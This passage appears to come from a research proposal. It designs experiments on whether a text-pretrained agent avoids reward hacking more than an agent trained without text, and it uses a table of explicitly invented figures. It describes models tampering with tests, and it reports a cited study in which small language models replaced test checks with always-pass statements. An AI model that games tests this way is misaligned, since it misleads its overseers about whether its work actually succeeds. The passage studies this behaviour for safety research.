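The dishonesty ratings matter because people have written a lot about why deleting tests is wrong and presumably nothing about invoices from 1969. If the text-pretrained agent picked up its objections from particular examples, it might refuse familiar exploits but use strange ones. In that case, restraint would make the gap narrower as the exploits got stranger. The table shows how many times as often the telescope agent might hack, again with invented figures:

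| People who thought of the exploit | Non-discovery | Objection to all cheating | Objection to familiar cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 6 | 60 | 600 |
| A few | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| None | 600 | 60 | 6 |

A constant gap would be inconclusive, because non-discovery and an objection to familiar cheating could cancel each other out. Researchers should therefore repeat the test after telling the agents about the exploits. If non-discovery explains the widening gap, this should close it at every level of plausibility. If the gap still widens, something else is responsible, such as difficulty understanding recordings of strange events.

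It is hard to be sure that different exploits are equally difficult, so researchers could also vary how plausible a single exploit looks by changing the names on the screen. Dubey and colleagues did this with the pictures in their video game. The file of tests could be called "tests", "holiday photos" or a meaningless code, with the same actions needed to tamper with it. The names mean nothing to the telescope agent, so its hacking rate shouldn't change. If it does, the researchers have altered more than plausibility. The text-pretrained agent may behave differently under a new name either because tampering no longer occurs to it or because it no longer recognises tampering as wrong. This test therefore also needs informed agents.

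### Differences that remain

Even if both agents know about the exploit, the one that is better at honest work has less reason to use it. The second step of the experiment could continue until both agents repair the same share of programs, but the telescope agent would probably need much more training. Researchers can't match ability and amount of training at the same time, so they should run one comparison with equal ability and another with equal training. If the text-pretrained agent hacks less only when it is also better at repairs, its dispositions may explain little of the difference.

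*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) shows how much the availability of rewards for honest work can matter. Wu and Tang trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The models did this in many attempts from the first step, but the rewritten tests usually still contained checks that the models' own programs failed. After about ten steps, the models went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they started rewriting the tests again, now replacing the checks with statements that always pass. Someone who looked only at step 20 might have concluded that the models preferred honest work.

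Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and found that stricter limits made successful hacking begin sooner. The last step of the proposed experiment would apply one such limit to both agents, so that the text-pretrained agent doesn't learn from more honest successes than the telescope agent. The researchers should also count failed attempts at tampering.

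The agents also see the task in different formats, one as words like "test" and "total" and the other as numbers. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021) considers replacing the words in text adventure games with arbitrary codes to find out how far agents rely on meaning. If the text-pretrained agent received the invoice task in such codes and began to hack as often as the telescope agent, its earlier good behaviour must have depended on reading the words. But the codes would hide both the familiar way to repair the program and the signs that tampering is wrong, so researchers would still have to compare informed and uninformed agents to find out which mattered.

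Using a language model that a company has already released would be much cheaper, but such a model may have gone through reinforcement learning that outsiders know little about, during which it could have found exploits or learned to avoid them. Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B partly because they regard both as belonging to the last generation of models before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a standard part of training. They also tested two newer Qwen3 models, which had already had such training. After training with editable tests, the Qwen3 models hacked in 79.0% and 75.2% of test problems, compared with 99.9% for Phi-4-mini and 78.9% for Llama. Earlier reinforcement learning clearly didn't prevent hacking, but we can't tell from these final rates how it affected the models' dispositions at the start.

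Choosing an older model doesn't reveal what was in its pretraining data. *Echo Chamber* trained its models from scratch because the data behind most released models is secret or poorly documented. Researchers could still give a released model information and permission separately, which might show whether it is restrained. It wouldn't show whether human text caused any restraint, because there would be no matching agent trained without that text.
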